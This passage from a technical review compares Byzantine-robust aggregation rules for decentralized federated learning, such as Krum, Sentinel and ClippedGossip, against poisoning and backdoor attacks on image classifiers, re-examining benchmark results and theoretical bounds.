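Suppose a node aggregates four models with a single parameter each: 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and, from an attacker, 9.0. The mean is 3.0. The median is 1.05, and so is the trimmed mean if the node drops one value at each end. The Krum scores are 65.7, 64.0, 62.5 and 192.0, so Krum keeps 1.1, which has the lowest score. The attacker still has a little influence, because Krum picks the honest value nearest to 9.0. *Sentinel* (Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of Krum that adds up only the distances to the closest models, which removes most of that influence.

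If a node in a ring holds 1.0 and receives 9.0 and 9.1 from two attackers, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all give 9.0, while the plain average gives 6.4. All three robust rules leave this node worse off than averaging does, because they treat its own honest model as the outlier.

These rules therefore need an honest majority among the models that one node holds, and an honest majority in the whole network does not guarantee that. Krum needs slightly more than a majority. *SoK* gives the condition as $f < n/2 - 1$, where $n$ is the number of models and $f$ the number of malicious ones. A node in a fully connected network of ten can tolerate up to three attackers, but a node in a ring holds only three models and can tolerate none. A node needs at least four neighbours to tolerate one attacker.

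### Rules that use the node's own model and data

FLTrust uses cosine similarity to compare each received update with a reference that the aggregator trained on clean data. A DFL node already has its own data for this, whereas a CFL server has to collect it first. Cosine similarity is 1 for updates that point in the same direction, 0 for updates at a right angle and −1 for updates that point in opposite directions. If the reference is (1, 1), an update of (2, 2) gets a similarity of 1, (1, 0) gets 0.71 and (−1, −1) gets −1. FLTrust changes negative similarities to 0, then averages the updates using the similarities as weights. It also limits the size of each update, because cosine similarity does not depend on size.

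Sentinel began as a master's thesis. Its author, Baltensperger (2023), in *A Secure Aggregation Protocol for Decentralized Federated Learning*, points out that without a trusted server every node has to check its neighbours' honesty for itself. Sentinel does so in three steps:

1. Similarity filter. The node calculates the cosine similarity between each received model and its own, layer by layer, and discards models whose average similarity is below a threshold.
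2. Loss check. The node tests the remaining models on at least 300 examples held back from its own data. The loss is a number that grows with the model's errors, and the node averages it over all rounds so far.
3. Norm limit. If a layer of a received model is longer, as a list of numbers, than the same layer of the node's own model, the node shrinks it to the same length. (The published pseudocode has the ratio upside down.)

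The node then takes a weighted average, with weights from the loss check. If $l_i$ is the average loss of the node's own model and $l_j$ that of a neighbour's, the neighbour's weight before normalization is

$$w_j = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(l_j - l_i,\, 0)}{l_i}\right)$$

and the node sets it to 0 if it falls below a second threshold. A tiny minimum for the denominator prevents division by zero. A model that does as well as the node's own gets the full weight of 1. Suppose the node's own loss is 0.2. A neighbour with a loss of 0.3 gets 0.61, and one with a loss of 1.0 gets 0.02. Early in training, when the node's own loss might be 0.8, the same gap of 0.1 reduces the weight only to 0.88. Sentinel thus becomes stricter as the node's own model improves.

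*Voyager* (2023) defends a node by changing its neighbours. Each node compares the models it receives with its own by cosine similarity. If one looks abnormal, the node searches its neighbours' neighbours for candidates with a good enough reputation, also calculated by cosine similarity. It connects to them, drops the malicious nodes and applies Krum to the models it then holds. It aims for enough connections to satisfy Krum's condition, which is seven in a ten-node network with two malicious nodes. In a ring, Voyager sent about 50% more data than Krum alone.

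The similarity thresholds leave smaller margins on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. On MNIST, honest models have a similarity of about 0.70 to each other and 0.44 to models trained on flipped labels, and the threshold is 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the similarities are 0.81 and 0.69 and the threshold is 0.7, so a label-flipping attacker falls only 0.01 below it. *Voyager* also derived these thresholds from the same attacks and datasets it used to test the defence.

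Sentinel evaluates models on the node's own data, so it doesn't need an honest majority. The ring node that holds 1.0 can discard both 9.0 and 9.1.

### Results for untargeted attacks

The clearest differences appear under random model poisoning. These are average F1-scores, in percent, on CIFAR-10 in the fully connected network:

| Rule | 10% attackers | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
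| FedAvg | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Krum | 66.0 | 67.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Median | 70.1 | 18.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| TrimmedMean | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| FLTrust | 52.3 | 51.3 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Sentinel | 67.1 | 65.5 | 67.1 | 66.8 | 67.4 |
| Voyager | 65.4 | 64.0 | 65.2 | 64.3 | 64.3 |

Median is already failing with 30% attackers. As long as attackers are a minority, the middle value lies within the range of the honest values, but three attackers can push it towards the edge of that range. Small errors in every parameter probably add up to a bad model.

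Feng and colleagues attribute Krum's collapse to the loss of the honest majority. That explanation requires the malicious models to resemble one another, but independent random noise should make them differ. Suppose each attacker's noise has squared length $R^2$ and the honest models are nearly the same. The squared distance is then about $R^2$ between an honest and a malicious model, and about $2R^2$ between two malicious models. Even with nine attackers, the one honest model would have a Krum score of $9R^2$ and each malicious model a score of $R^2 + 8 \times 2R^2 = 17R^2$, so Krum should keep the honest one. The attackers may have added nearly identical noise, perhaps from a shared random seed. If so, the benchmark understates how well Krum withstands attackers who don't coordinate.

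At low attacker shares, Sentinel is rarely the best choice. In the fully connected network with 10% or 30% attackers, there are 18 combinations of dataset, untargeted attack and share, and another rule beats Sentinel in 16 of them. With 50% or more, Sentinel comes first in 24 of 27. The scores on MNIST show the change:

| Attack on MNIST | Rule | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
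| Label flipping | FedAvg | 94.1 | 95.9 | 82.7 | 35.2 | 0.9 |
| | Krum | 95.8 | 95.6 | 47.4 | 30.5 | 0.3 |
| | Median | 97.1 | 96.0 | 75.3 | 18.4 | 0.1 |
| | Sentinel | 95.1 | 85.9 | 88.9 | 88.4 | 89.2 |
| Sample poisoning | FedAvg | 97.3 | 96.3 | 93.9 | 91.3 | 75.8 |
| | Krum | 95.6 | 93.2 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| | Median | 95.3 | 94.6 | 93.2 | 60.4 | 2.2 |
| | Sentinel | 95.6 | 87.4 | 86.0 | 86.9 | 87.9 |

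Under sample poisoning, plain averaging beats Sentinel at every share of malicious nodes up to 70%. Once half the nodes are malicious, Krum does far worse than plain averaging, which has no defence. An average still includes the honest half of the models, but Krum selects a single model, so a node that selects a malicious one loses its own training from that round.

### Why majority rules struggle in sparse networks

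Feng and colleagues conclude that the rules from CFL work better in dense networks, because a node with few neighbours is more likely to face a malicious majority. This is right when attackers are a minority overall. As calculated earlier, three attackers among ten nodes can't form a majority anywhere in a fully connected network, but in a ring, an honest node has an 8% chance that both its neighbours are attackers.

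When attackers make up half the network or more, sparseness can help. With five attackers, the fully connected network gives every honest node a tie. In the ring, the chance that both neighbours are malicious is 10/36, or 28%, so 72% of honest nodes still have an honest majority. With seven attackers, 42% do, compared with none in the fully connected network. Median's scores under label flipping fit this pattern:

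| Median, label flipping | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 96.0 | 75.3 | 18.4 |
| MNIST, ring | 95.7 | 86.8 | 72.1 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 68.4 | 12.5 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ring | 70.5 | 63.7 | 1.9 |

This contradicts Feng and colleagues' statement that results are worse in the ring and star than in the fully connected network. But under model poisoning with 30% attackers, Median does worse on MNIST in the ring (67.6%) than in the fully connected network (76.0%).

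The star is harder for rules that rely on a majority, because an outer node holds only two models, its own and the hub's. The median of two values is their average, and two models always have equal Krum scores, so the outcome under either rule depends on whether the hub is honest. On FashionMNIST under label flipping, models trained with Krum in the star score 80.7, 0.6, 80.2, 27.6 and 0.4% as the attacker share rises. This could happen if the hub was malicious in the run with 30% attackers and honest in the run with 50%, but Feng and colleagues don't report which nodes were attackers.

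### Results for targeted attacks

For targeted attacks the measure is the attack success rate, so lower is better. These figures are for the fully connected network:

| Attack | Rule | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted label flipping, MNIST | FedAvg | 0.4 | 25.5 | 74.9 | 76.5 | 78.8 |
| | Krum | 0.7 | 0.4 | 97.3 | 96.3 | 97.0 |
| | Sentinel | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
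| | Voyager | 0.4 | 22.4 | 64.7 | 65.0 | 68.7 |
| Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | FedAvg | 2.6 | 38.3 | 46.7 | 60.2 | 71.6 |
| | Krum | 2.3 | 36.9 | 37.0 | 58.5 | 61.5 |
| | Sentinel | 2.3 | 38.5 | 36.8 | 53.5 | 67.5 |
| | Voyager | 2.3 | 32.8 | 40.9 | 52.1 | 62.4 |

Sentinel keeps the success rate of targeted label flipping at or below 1.6% on all three datasets and in all three fixed topologies. Its loss check gives the malicious models little weight. Suppose a node's own model has a loss of 0.1, and a malicious model has a loss of 4 on sevens but matches the node's model on the other nine digits. If a tenth of the test examples are sevens, the malicious model's average loss is 0.49 and its weight falls to 0.02.

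Some of the other rules reduce this attack's success rate on MNIST, although Feng and colleagues write that the other rules are ineffective against it. With 30% attackers, Krum cuts the rate from 25.5% to 0.4%, TrimmedMean to 3.0% and Median to 5.1%. On FashionMNIST with the same share of attackers, Krum raises it from 0 to 25%.

The loss check can't detect a backdoored model, because the node's test examples don't contain the X that triggers the error. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, Sentinel still keeps the attack's success rate below 7% in the fully connected network, so the similarity filter probably catches the malicious models there. On CIFAR-10 it hardly improves on plain averaging, and in the ring with 90% attackers the success rate reaches 81.3%. Feng and colleagues suggest that a backdoor in a larger model doesn't change the similarity or the loss much. Baltensperger had already concluded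 that backdoors require more sophisticated defences in any federated architecture.

Other work supports the finding that TrimmedMean performs poorly against backdoors. *Byzantine Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Learning Systems that Exchange Chunked Models* (Donev, 2025) cites peer-to-peer experiments in which a small coalition of attackers achieved 100% backdoor success against a rule of this type. The models also learned more slowly than they did with no defence.

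### Irregularities in the benchmark

DART gives no error ranges, but Feng and colleagues report ranges of about ±2 to ±3 points in the Sentinel paper for CIFAR-10 with IID data and no attack. Sentinel's lead of two or three points over Voyager in DART could therefore be chance.

Other discrepancies are too large to be due to chance. A server and a fully connected node choose among the same ten models, so Krum should score about the same in CFL and fully connected DFL. On FashionMNIST with half the nodes flipping labels, it scores 80.9% in CFL and 0.3% in DFL. With an even split, Krum could pick either an honest or a malicious model, but the gap remains with 70% attackers, where it scores 60.8% in CFL and 0.4% in DFL.

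Krum scores 96.1, 1.6, 1.2, 94.3 and 0.3% on the MNIST ring under label flipping. The 1.6%, with three attackers, is an average over seven honest nodes, so all seven failed. Local majorities can't explain this. Three attackers in a ring can surround at most two honest nodes, and those two have no honest neighbours to pass a bad model to. The other five always hold at least two honest models out of three. The recovery to 94.3% with seven attackers is possible if the three honest nodes happened to sit side by side, since each would then have an honest majority. Random placement puts them side by side one time in twelve.

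TrimmedMean scores 1.8% on CIFAR-10 when one node in ten flips labels, while plain averaging scores 72.9%. Feng and colleagues don't report how many values they trimmed, but no choice would explain a score this low. In the ring, where TrimmedMean also scores 1.8%, a node has three values for each parameter. Dropping the highest and lowest would make the rule identical to Median, which scores 72.7%, and dropping none would make it plain averaging, which scores 64.0%. The implementation or the runs must have contained an error, so DART's results for TrimmedMean are weak evidence about the rule.

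Voyager's results for targeted attacks are suspiciously regular. In the fully connected network, Voyager's attack success rate is between 84% and 90% of plain averaging's in all 26 cases where plain averaging's rate is above 1%. It even follows plain averaging's unexpected drop on MNIST backdoors between 70% and 90% attackers. Voyager's last step is Krum, so its results should resemble Krum's when the similarity check misses the attack, but Krum's are scattered widely above and below plain averaging's. Feng and colleagues don't comment on the pattern, and these results are weak evidence about Voyager until someone repeats the runs.

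### Does Sentinel do better than training alone?

If Sentinel discards all nine received models at a 90% attacker share, the one honest node trains on its own data and nothing else. Its F1-score on CIFAR-10 in the fully connected network is 67.4% under all three untargeted attacks, which is what one would expect if none of the attacks reached it. The 90% column is therefore a rough estimate of the local-only baseline, which DART doesn't include. The table gives the range of Sentinel's scores over the three untargeted attacks:

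| Dataset | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 66.1–67.1 | 65.5–67.4 | 65.4–67.1 | 65.9–66.8 | 67.4 |
| FashionMNIST | 76.7–77.9 | 75.5–76.3 | 76.0–79.3 | 74.3–75.6 | 75.2–76.6 |
| MNIST | 95.1–97.8 | 85.9–89.2 | 86.0–88.9 | 86.9–88.4 | 87.6–89.2 |

Honest neighbours seem to help only on MNIST with a single attacker. With three attackers, each honest node still has six honest neighbours, yet it scores no better than the node that has none. On CIFAR-10, even eight honest neighbours make no visible difference. Sentinel may be discarding honest models along with malicious ones. If so, its scores stay flat as the share of attackers grows as much because nodes are learning alone as because Sentinel resists the attack.

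Cooperation can improve models on this task. In the Sentinel paper, Feng and colleagues measured F1-scores on CIFAR-10 without attackers of 75.4% for Sentinel and 76.4% for plain averaging. When 80% of nodes sent noisy models, Sentinel still scored at least 72%, within 4 points of plain averaging without attackers. That is at least 5 points above DART's results for 70% and 90% attackers, a difference DART does not explain. The Sentinel paper also reports 67.1% for Krum without attackers, so Krum too may lose most of the benefit of cooperation by keeping a single model.

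Voyager's scores on CIFAR-10 also leave it unclear how much the defence gains from cooperation. In a fully connected network, Voyager has no new neighbours to find, so with nine attackers it can only drop existing ones. It then scores 64 to 66%, close to Sentinel. A baseline run with no communication between nodes would show how much either defence gains from cooperation, and later experiments with moving devices include one.

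### Uneven data and partial models

All the DART results are for IID data. The Sentinel paper, by Feng and colleagues, also tested uneven data, split randomly so that nodes held different proportions of each class. With this split and no attacker, Sentinel scored 44.8% on CIFAR-10, 15 points below plain averaging (59.9%), while Krum scored 37.5%. Sentinel did especially badly under label flipping, and did worse than Krum under model poisoning. An honest node with unusual data produces a model that differs from its neighbours' and has a high loss on their examples, so it does poorly on both of Sentinel's checks.

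In a later test, for a June 2025 bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Donev ran Sentinel in a network where each node has three neighbours and sends each of them a different third of its parameters to protect privacy. About 19% of the nodes were malicious, and the task was again CIFAR-10. Sentinel didn't lower accuracy, but it failed to stop either a backdoor or untargeted label flipping. Limiting the size of updates reduced the effect of the attacks but also lowered accuracy. Sentinel's similarity and loss checks were designed for complete models, which nodes in this system never receive, so the result doesn't show that Sentinel would fail if nodes exchanged complete models.

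## Corrupted data without an attacker: where it sits in the network

Nodes can also damage each other's models by accident, for example when a faulty sensor or a careless annotator corrupts the data on a node that otherwise follows the protocol. DART's sample poisoning resembles this case, and its MNIST models still scored 97% with one noisy node in ten. But in DART, Feng and colleagues varied only the number of bad nodes. *The Built-In Robustness of Decentralized Federated Averaging to Bad Data* (Sabella, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) kept the amount of bad data fixed and varied how it was distributed. The bad data did far less harm when it was all on one node than when it was spread across many, even though that one node was the most central in the network.

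They attribute this to averaging, which they think prevents any single node from having disproportionate influence. That explanation depends on the mixing weights, and it fails if the node is malicious.

### Fifty nodes and two similar digits

The networks have 50 nodes, connected by the Barabási–Albert method, which adds nodes one at a time and is more likely to link them to nodes that already have many links. Here, each new node is added with one link, so a few hubs have many neighbours and most nodes have very few, often just one.

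All nodes start from the same parameters. In each of up to 1,000 rounds, every node trains a small convolutional network on its share of MNIST for up to five epochs, then averages its model with its neighbours', weighting each model by the size of its training dataset.

Sabella and colleagues corrupted only the nines. They used a generative network that turns an image into a short list of numbers and can rebuild an image from such a list. They blended the numbers for a nine with those for a four, rebuilt the image and kept the label "9". (The published blending formula has the two weights swapped.) At a strength of 0.5, the image is halfway between the two digits. At 0.95 it is practically a four, so the corruption amounts to labelling fours as nines. The main results use 0.95 because only that strength had a pronounced effect.

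Between 10% and 90% of all the nines were corrupted, in one of two arrangements:

- Spread. The most central nodes hold the corrupted nines and no clean ones. At 90% corruption, this applies to 45 nodes, and only the five least central have clean nines.
- Concentrated. The most central node holds all the corrupted nines, and the other 49 share the clean ones equally.

The digits other than nine are divided evenly among the nodes in both cases. With roughly 6,000 training images per digit, each node has about 120 images of each of these digits. In the concentrated case at 90% corruption, the central node also holds about 5,400 corrupted nines, while each other node has about 12 clean nines.

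### Results for the two arrangements

The table gives F1-scores in percent for the two affected digits, at 90% corruption and a strength of 0.95. Each score comes from the best round of its run, so all of them are somewhat inflated. "Pooled" means one model trained on all the data in one place.

| Training | Corrupted nines | F1 for fours | F1 for nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFL | none | 98.6–98.9 | 97.6–98.2 |
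| DFL | spread over 45 nodes | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| DFL | all on the most central node | 92.7 | 88.6 |
| CFL | none | 98.6–99.2 | 97.6–98.5 |
| CFL | spread over 45 clients | 66.6 | 79.0 |
| CFL | all on one client | 95.2 | 92.9 |
| Pooled | none | 99.1 | 98.0 |
| Pooled | 90% of all nines | 83.7 | 83.1 |

Overall accuracy in DFL fell by at most 10 percentage points when the corruption was spread out, a drop Sabella and colleagues call mild, and by less when it was concentrated. But overall accuracy is a poor measure of robustness to this fault, because a model that classifies every four as a nine and makes no other mistake also loses only about 10 points.

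In the spread case, performance drops more on fours than on nines, although nobody altered the fours. Sabella and colleagues suggest that the corrupted images help the model generalize about nines. A simpler explanation is that every training image that looks like a nine is labelled "9", whereas on a corrupted node the images that look like fours are labelled "4" and "9" about equally often. A model that recognized every nine but read 53% of the fours as nines would have F1-scores of 64% for fours and 79% for nines, close to the measured 64.0% and 75.8%.

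The order reverses in the concentrated case, where nines do worse. Part of that loss may come from missing data, because the corruption also removes 5,400 real nines from the network and leaves only 600. Sabella and colleagues didn't run a control that deleted those nines instead of corrupting them. The models may also have learned to tell generated images from real ones, which would make this corruption less harmful than ordinary labelling errors.

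The two arrangements contain the same amount of bad data but very different numbers of bad models. In CFL, which also weights clients by dataset size, the corrupted clients contribute 90% of the average when the bad data is spread out and only 11% when one client holds it all. Pooled training has no such limit, since each corrupted image counts as much as any other image. Pooled training does better than DFL when the bad data is spread out, but it does worse when one client holds it all, and the lack of a limit probably explains the worse result.

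Sabella and colleagues cautiously conclude from this comparison that DFL can withstand unevenly distributed corruption better than pooled training, but that this doesn't make it more robust in general. They also conclude that CFL is more robust than DFL in the long run. The evidence for that is clearest in the concentrated case. In the spread case, the gap for fours is smaller than the ±3.4-point margin of error.

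### Does it matter that the node is central?

The single corrupted node in the paper's experiments was always the most central one, so the experiments can't show what difference its position makes. The abstract nevertheless claims that concentrated corruption does less harm regardless of the node's centrality.

A less central node would probably do even less harm. *Topology-Aware Knowledge Propagation in Decentralized Learning* (Sakarvadia, Hudson and colleagues, 2025) placed unusual data on a single node in 33-node Barabási–Albert networks, trying each of the four best-connected nodes in turn. The fewer neighbours the node had, the fewer other nodes learned from its data. Position also matters for deliberate attacks. In *Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025), attacks whose nodes were chosen using the structure of the graph did more damage than rival schemes.

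The claim that averaging denies any node a disproportionate influence is doubtful even for Sabella and colleagues' own networks. At 90% corruption, the central node has about 6,480 images and every other node about 1,090, so its model gets six times the weight. A node with no other neighbour takes 86% of its new model from it. Under repeated averaging with these weights, node $i$'s share of influence on the final result is proportional to

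$$|D_i| \sum_{j \in N(i) \cup \{i\}} |D_j|$$

where $|D_i|$ is the size of its dataset. If the central node has ten neighbours, its share is about a third, compared with 11% for the same client in CFL. This may be why DFL did worse than CFL in the concentrated case. It also means that DFL held up fairly well even though one corrupted node had a great deal of influence.

With Metropolis weights, a node's position stops mattering in the long run. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* for nodes that train normally on wrong labels. Averaging with these weights leaves the mean of all the models unchanged. Only local training moves that mean, and each of $n$ nodes contributes $1/n$ of the movement wherever it is in the network. After enough rounds, the bound on the error depends on the share of poisoned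 nodes in the whole network, not on the topology.

One experiment tested centrality with ten nodes that each held a single MNIST digit, and one node had its label $b$ changed to $9-b$. In the fan topology, the nine honest nodes form a line and the poisoned node is linked to all of them. Plain averaging remained accurate there, while five robust rules did much worse. This advantage depends on the data being very uneven across nodes, since the robust rules did better than averaging with IID data in the same topology.

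### Why normal training limits the damage

Suppose the model has a single parameter $\theta$ and averaging brings all nodes to the same value in each round. The value $\theta = 0$ fits the honest nodes' data best, and $\theta = b$ fits the faulty node's data best. Let $w$ be the faulty node's share of influence and $\eta$ the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps.

1. All nodes, including the faulty one, start the round from the same average $\theta$.
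2. Training changes an honest node's value by $-\eta\theta$ and the faulty node's value by $-\eta(\theta - b)$. Each change is proportional to the distance from the value that fits the node's data.
3. Averaging combines the results into $\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta(\theta - wb)$.

$\theta$ settles at $wb$. If the faulty node has 2% of the influence, $\theta$ moves 2% of the way from 0 to $b$ and stays there in later rounds, because the honest nodes' correction grows as $\theta$ moves away from 0, while the faulty node's push shrinks. If 45 of 50 equally influential nodes have the same fault, $\theta$ moves 90% of the way.

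Wrong labels also can't make an update arbitrarily large, though they do change its direction. In the last layer of a standard classifier, one training image changes the parameters in proportion to $(q - y)x$, where $q$ is the list of predicted probabilities, $y$ has a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere, and $x$ is the layer's input. Every entry of $q - y$ lies between −1 and 1 whatever the label, so for a given $x$ the size of the change has a fixed limit.

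This protection requires honest data that oppose the fault. If the honest data have no bearing on $\theta$, only the faulty node affects it, so averaging delays the damage but $\theta$ eventually reaches $b$ however small $w$ is. In the experiments by Sabella and colleagues, every node had clean fours and, in the concentrated case, 49 of the 50 had clean nines. Nodes with at least one clean neighbour scored above the network's average on fours. Sabella and colleagues suggest that denser networks may therefore be more resilient, though they did not test one. Honest data offer much less opposition to a backdoor, as in DART. *Data Poisoning Attacks in Gossip Learning* (2024) studied backdoors planted by nodes that deviate from the protocol only in their training, and found that the damage varied with the topology.

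Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) derived a similar result with statistical methods in *Adaptive Decentralized Federated Learning for Robust Optimization*. With plain averaging, faulty nodes bias the model in proportion to their share of the network. More data per node reduces random error but not this bias, which is a problem for a small group of hospitals with large datasets. Wu and colleagues chose the faulty nodes at random and gave all nodes datasets of equal size, so they didn't test concentration or centrality.

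One proposed remedy has each node measure how strongly its own data conflict with a preliminary shared model and reduce its learning rate accordingly. On CIFAR-10 with non-IID data and 50 nodes, 15 to 35% of which had wrong labels, this was about as accurate as training without the faulty nodes. But the remedy depends on faulty nodes reducing their own learning rates, which a malicious node would not do.

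### What a malicious node can do differently

The argument for $wb$ assumes that a node starts from the current average, trains normally on data fixed in advance, and sends the result. A malicious node can break that assumption in several ways.

It can scale up its change. If it multiplies the change by $c$ before sending its model, the parameter settles at

$$\theta = \frac{wc}{1 - w + wc}\,b$$

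With $w$ = 2% and $c$ = 49, one node in fifty has as much influence on $\theta$ as the other 49 combined, so $\theta$ ends up halfway to $b$.

An attacker can repeat the same push in every round by adding a fixed amount $v$ to the average it received, whereas a faulty node's push fades as $\theta$ approaches $b$. Where honest data pull $\theta$ back, it settles at $wv/((1-w)\eta)$, or about $2v$ for $w$ = 2% and $\eta$ = 0.01. Where they don't, $\theta$ grows without limit by $wv$ per round, reaching $20v$ after 1,000 rounds.

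Malicious nodes can also coordinate. If ten nodes in fifty have unrelated faults that push at random towards $b$ or $-b$, much of the effect cancels out, and the parameter typically shifts by about 6% of $b$. Ten attackers who all push towards $b$ shift it by 20% of $b$, even without scaling. The spread arrangement resembles coordination because all 45 nodes have the same fault. Nodes can share a fault by accident, for instance if they all use the same defective labelling software, but independent faults would probably do less damage.

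Peng and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't cover nodes that manipulate models or data freely, since it assumes a limit on how far a poisoned node's training can pull away from the honest average. For training with a server, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, proved that attackers who can send anything are more harmful than attackers who corrupt their data beforehand and then follow the protocol. They measured how much changing one training example can alter the final model. The greater this sensitivity, the weaker the guarantee on how well the model does on new data. With $f$ bad nodes among $n$, corrupted data increases the sensitivity in proportion to $f/(n-f)$. Attackers who can send anything increase it at least in proportion to $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$ as $f$ approaches half of $n$. As the share of bad nodes rises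 from a third to 49%, the first expression grows from 0.5 to 0.96 and the second from 1 to 4.9. The proof uses attackers who watch all communication and change their behaviour on a certain signal, which attackers can't do if they only corrupt their data beforehand.

An attacker who controls only the data can still be much more dangerous than a faulty node. The limit on $(q - y)x$ holds for wrong labels, but an attacker who also chooses the images can make $x$ very large. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that in a broad class of personalized federated systems, where each participant keeps its own model, crafted data can reproduce any attack on the training updates. Experiments with accidental errors therefore can't show how much damage crafted data would do.

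## ClippedGossip: how many attackers a network graph can tolerate

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) proposed a rule under which a node moves towards each neighbour's model by no more than a set distance. This limits the effect of a malicious node, which can send any model. The rule was first called self-centered clipping, and "gossip" is a common name for repeated averaging between neighbours. The paper also derived how much weight attackers can have in a given network before the rule loses its guarantee. This limit is close to zero in sparse networks, and later work shows that part of this weakness is unavoidable.

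### How clipping works

In the notation used so far, node $i$ computes

$$\theta_i^{\text{new}} = \theta_i + \sum_{j \in N(i)} w_{ij}\,\text{clip}(\theta_j - \theta_i,\ \tau_i), \qquad \text{clip}(z, \tau) = \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert z \rVert}\right) z$$

If a neighbour's model lies within distance $\tau_i$ of the node's own, the node averages it in as usual. Otherwise, the node shortens the difference between the two models to length $\tau_i$, keeping its direction.

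Suppose a node holds 1.0, a malicious neighbour sends 9.0, the mixing weight is 1/3 and the clipping limit is 0.5. Plain averaging would move the node by 8/3, or 2.67. Clipping would move it by 0.5/3, or 0.17, and sending 9,000 instead of 9 would not move it any further. The ring node between two attackers, which held 1.0 and received 9.0 and 9.1, would end up at 1.33 with clipping, whereas the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all took it to 9.0.

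However, the attacker can repeat the push in every round, so the honest neighbours have to pull the node back at least as fast. Clipping slows them down too if their models differ from the node's by more than the limit. The limit therefore has to be tight enough to restrain attackers but loose enough to let honest nodes learn from one another.

The proof uses the limit

$$\tau_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{\delta_i} \sum_{j\ \text{honest}} w_{ij} \lVert \theta_i - \theta_j \rVert^2}$$

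where $\delta_i$ is the total mixing weight of node $i$'s malicious neighbours. As El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui (2025) point out in *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning*, no node can calculate this without knowing who the attackers are. He and colleagues also give a practical version, which sums over the node's closest neighbours and omits the factor $1/\delta_i$. The convergence proof doesn't cover it. They describe it as slightly smaller than the theoretical limit, but if the closest neighbours are the honest ones, it is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{\delta_i}$. With a malicious weight of 10%, that makes it about a third of the theoretical value.

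Papers also disagree about how much the exact limit matters. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) calls it a very sensitive parameter. He and colleagues found similar accuracy with limits from 0.1 to 10 against three attacks, but they tested only one small network, with ten honest nodes and two attackers.

### The two quantities that decide the outcome

The first part of the guarantee concerns the attackers' influence, measured by $\delta_{\max}$, the largest malicious mixing weight $\delta_i$ at any honest node. He et al. argue that the share of attackers in the whole network is irrelevant. One attacker with strong links to every node can do great damage, while many attackers with weak links may do hardly any.

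The spectral gap, $\gamma$, measures how fast information spreads among the honest nodes. To calculate it, one removes the attackers and returns their weight to the honest nodes they were attached to. The gap is the fraction of the disagreement between honest nodes that one round of averaging is certain to remove. For example, if the nodes on the line a–b–c hold 1, 0 and −1 and average with Metropolis weights, they hold 2/3, 0 and −2/3 after one round, so a third of the disagreement has gone. Disagreement shrinks at least this fast from any other starting values, so $\gamma$ is 1/3. The gap is 0 if the honest nodes are disconnected and 1 if they all average with one another using equal weights.

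He and colleagues prove that one round of ClippedGossip multiplies the honest nodes' distance from their original average by at most

$$1 - \gamma + \sqrt{32\,\delta_{\max}}$$

Honest averaging shrinks the distance by $\gamma$ and the attackers can undo up to $\sqrt{32\,\delta_{\max}}$ of that. Progress is therefore certain only if

$$\delta_{\max} < \frac{\gamma^2}{32}$$

This condition is very strict. In a fully connected network with equal weights, it allows an attacker share of about 2.9%, so it doesn't cover even one attacker among ten nodes. If one node in a ring of ten is malicious, the other nine form a line with a gap of 0.04. The condition then allows a malicious weight of 0.005%, while the attacker's weight is 33%. Two attackers who aren't next to each other cut the ring in two, which makes the gap 0.

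Lie He and colleagues write that clipping provably ensures robustness with, for example, a spectral gap $\gamma$ of 0.35 and 10% attackers. Their proof requires the malicious weight around each node to be below $\gamma^2/32$, which is only 0.38% at that gap, so the proof doesn't support the claim. They also write that their guarantee holds for nodes surrounded by a malicious majority, but this can be true only if those attackers carry very little weight. The gap can't be much larger than the total weight any honest node gives its honest neighbours, so a malicious weight below $\gamma^2/32$ is always far smaller than the honest weight around the same node.

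For training, the theorem bounds how far the average honest model remains from a point where further training would no longer change it. After enough rounds, the bound is proportional to

$$\frac{\delta_{\max}\,\zeta^2}{\gamma^2}$$

where $\zeta^2$ measures how much the honest nodes' data pull the model in different directions. With IID data, $\zeta^2$ is 0 and the remaining error disappears. With non-IID data, it stays however long the nodes train, and halving the gap makes the bound four times as large. The result also requires each node to smooth its training steps over many rounds, a technique called momentum, which leaves less random variation for an attacker to hide in.

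### Why a bottleneck helps the attacker

The worst networks for this rule consist of well-connected groups with few links between them. He and colleagues use the example of a dumbbell, which is two cliques (groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else) joined by a single link. With ten nodes in each clique, the gap is 0.0154, and disagreement between the cliques takes about 45 rounds to halve because all information between them has to pass through that link. An attacker attached to a node at one end of the link only has to cancel the influence of one honest neighbour to keep the cliques apart.

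He and colleagues also prove that some networks of this kind defeat every possible rule. Each honest node holds a 0 or a 1, and the nodes want to agree on the average. Every node in clique A holds 0. Clique A has one link to clique B and one link to an attacker, who pretends to be the entrance to another clique just like B. Consider two cases:

- Every node in B holds 0, and the attacker simulates a clique of ones. The true average is 0.
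- Every node in B holds 1, and the attacker simulates a clique of zeros. The true average is 0.5.

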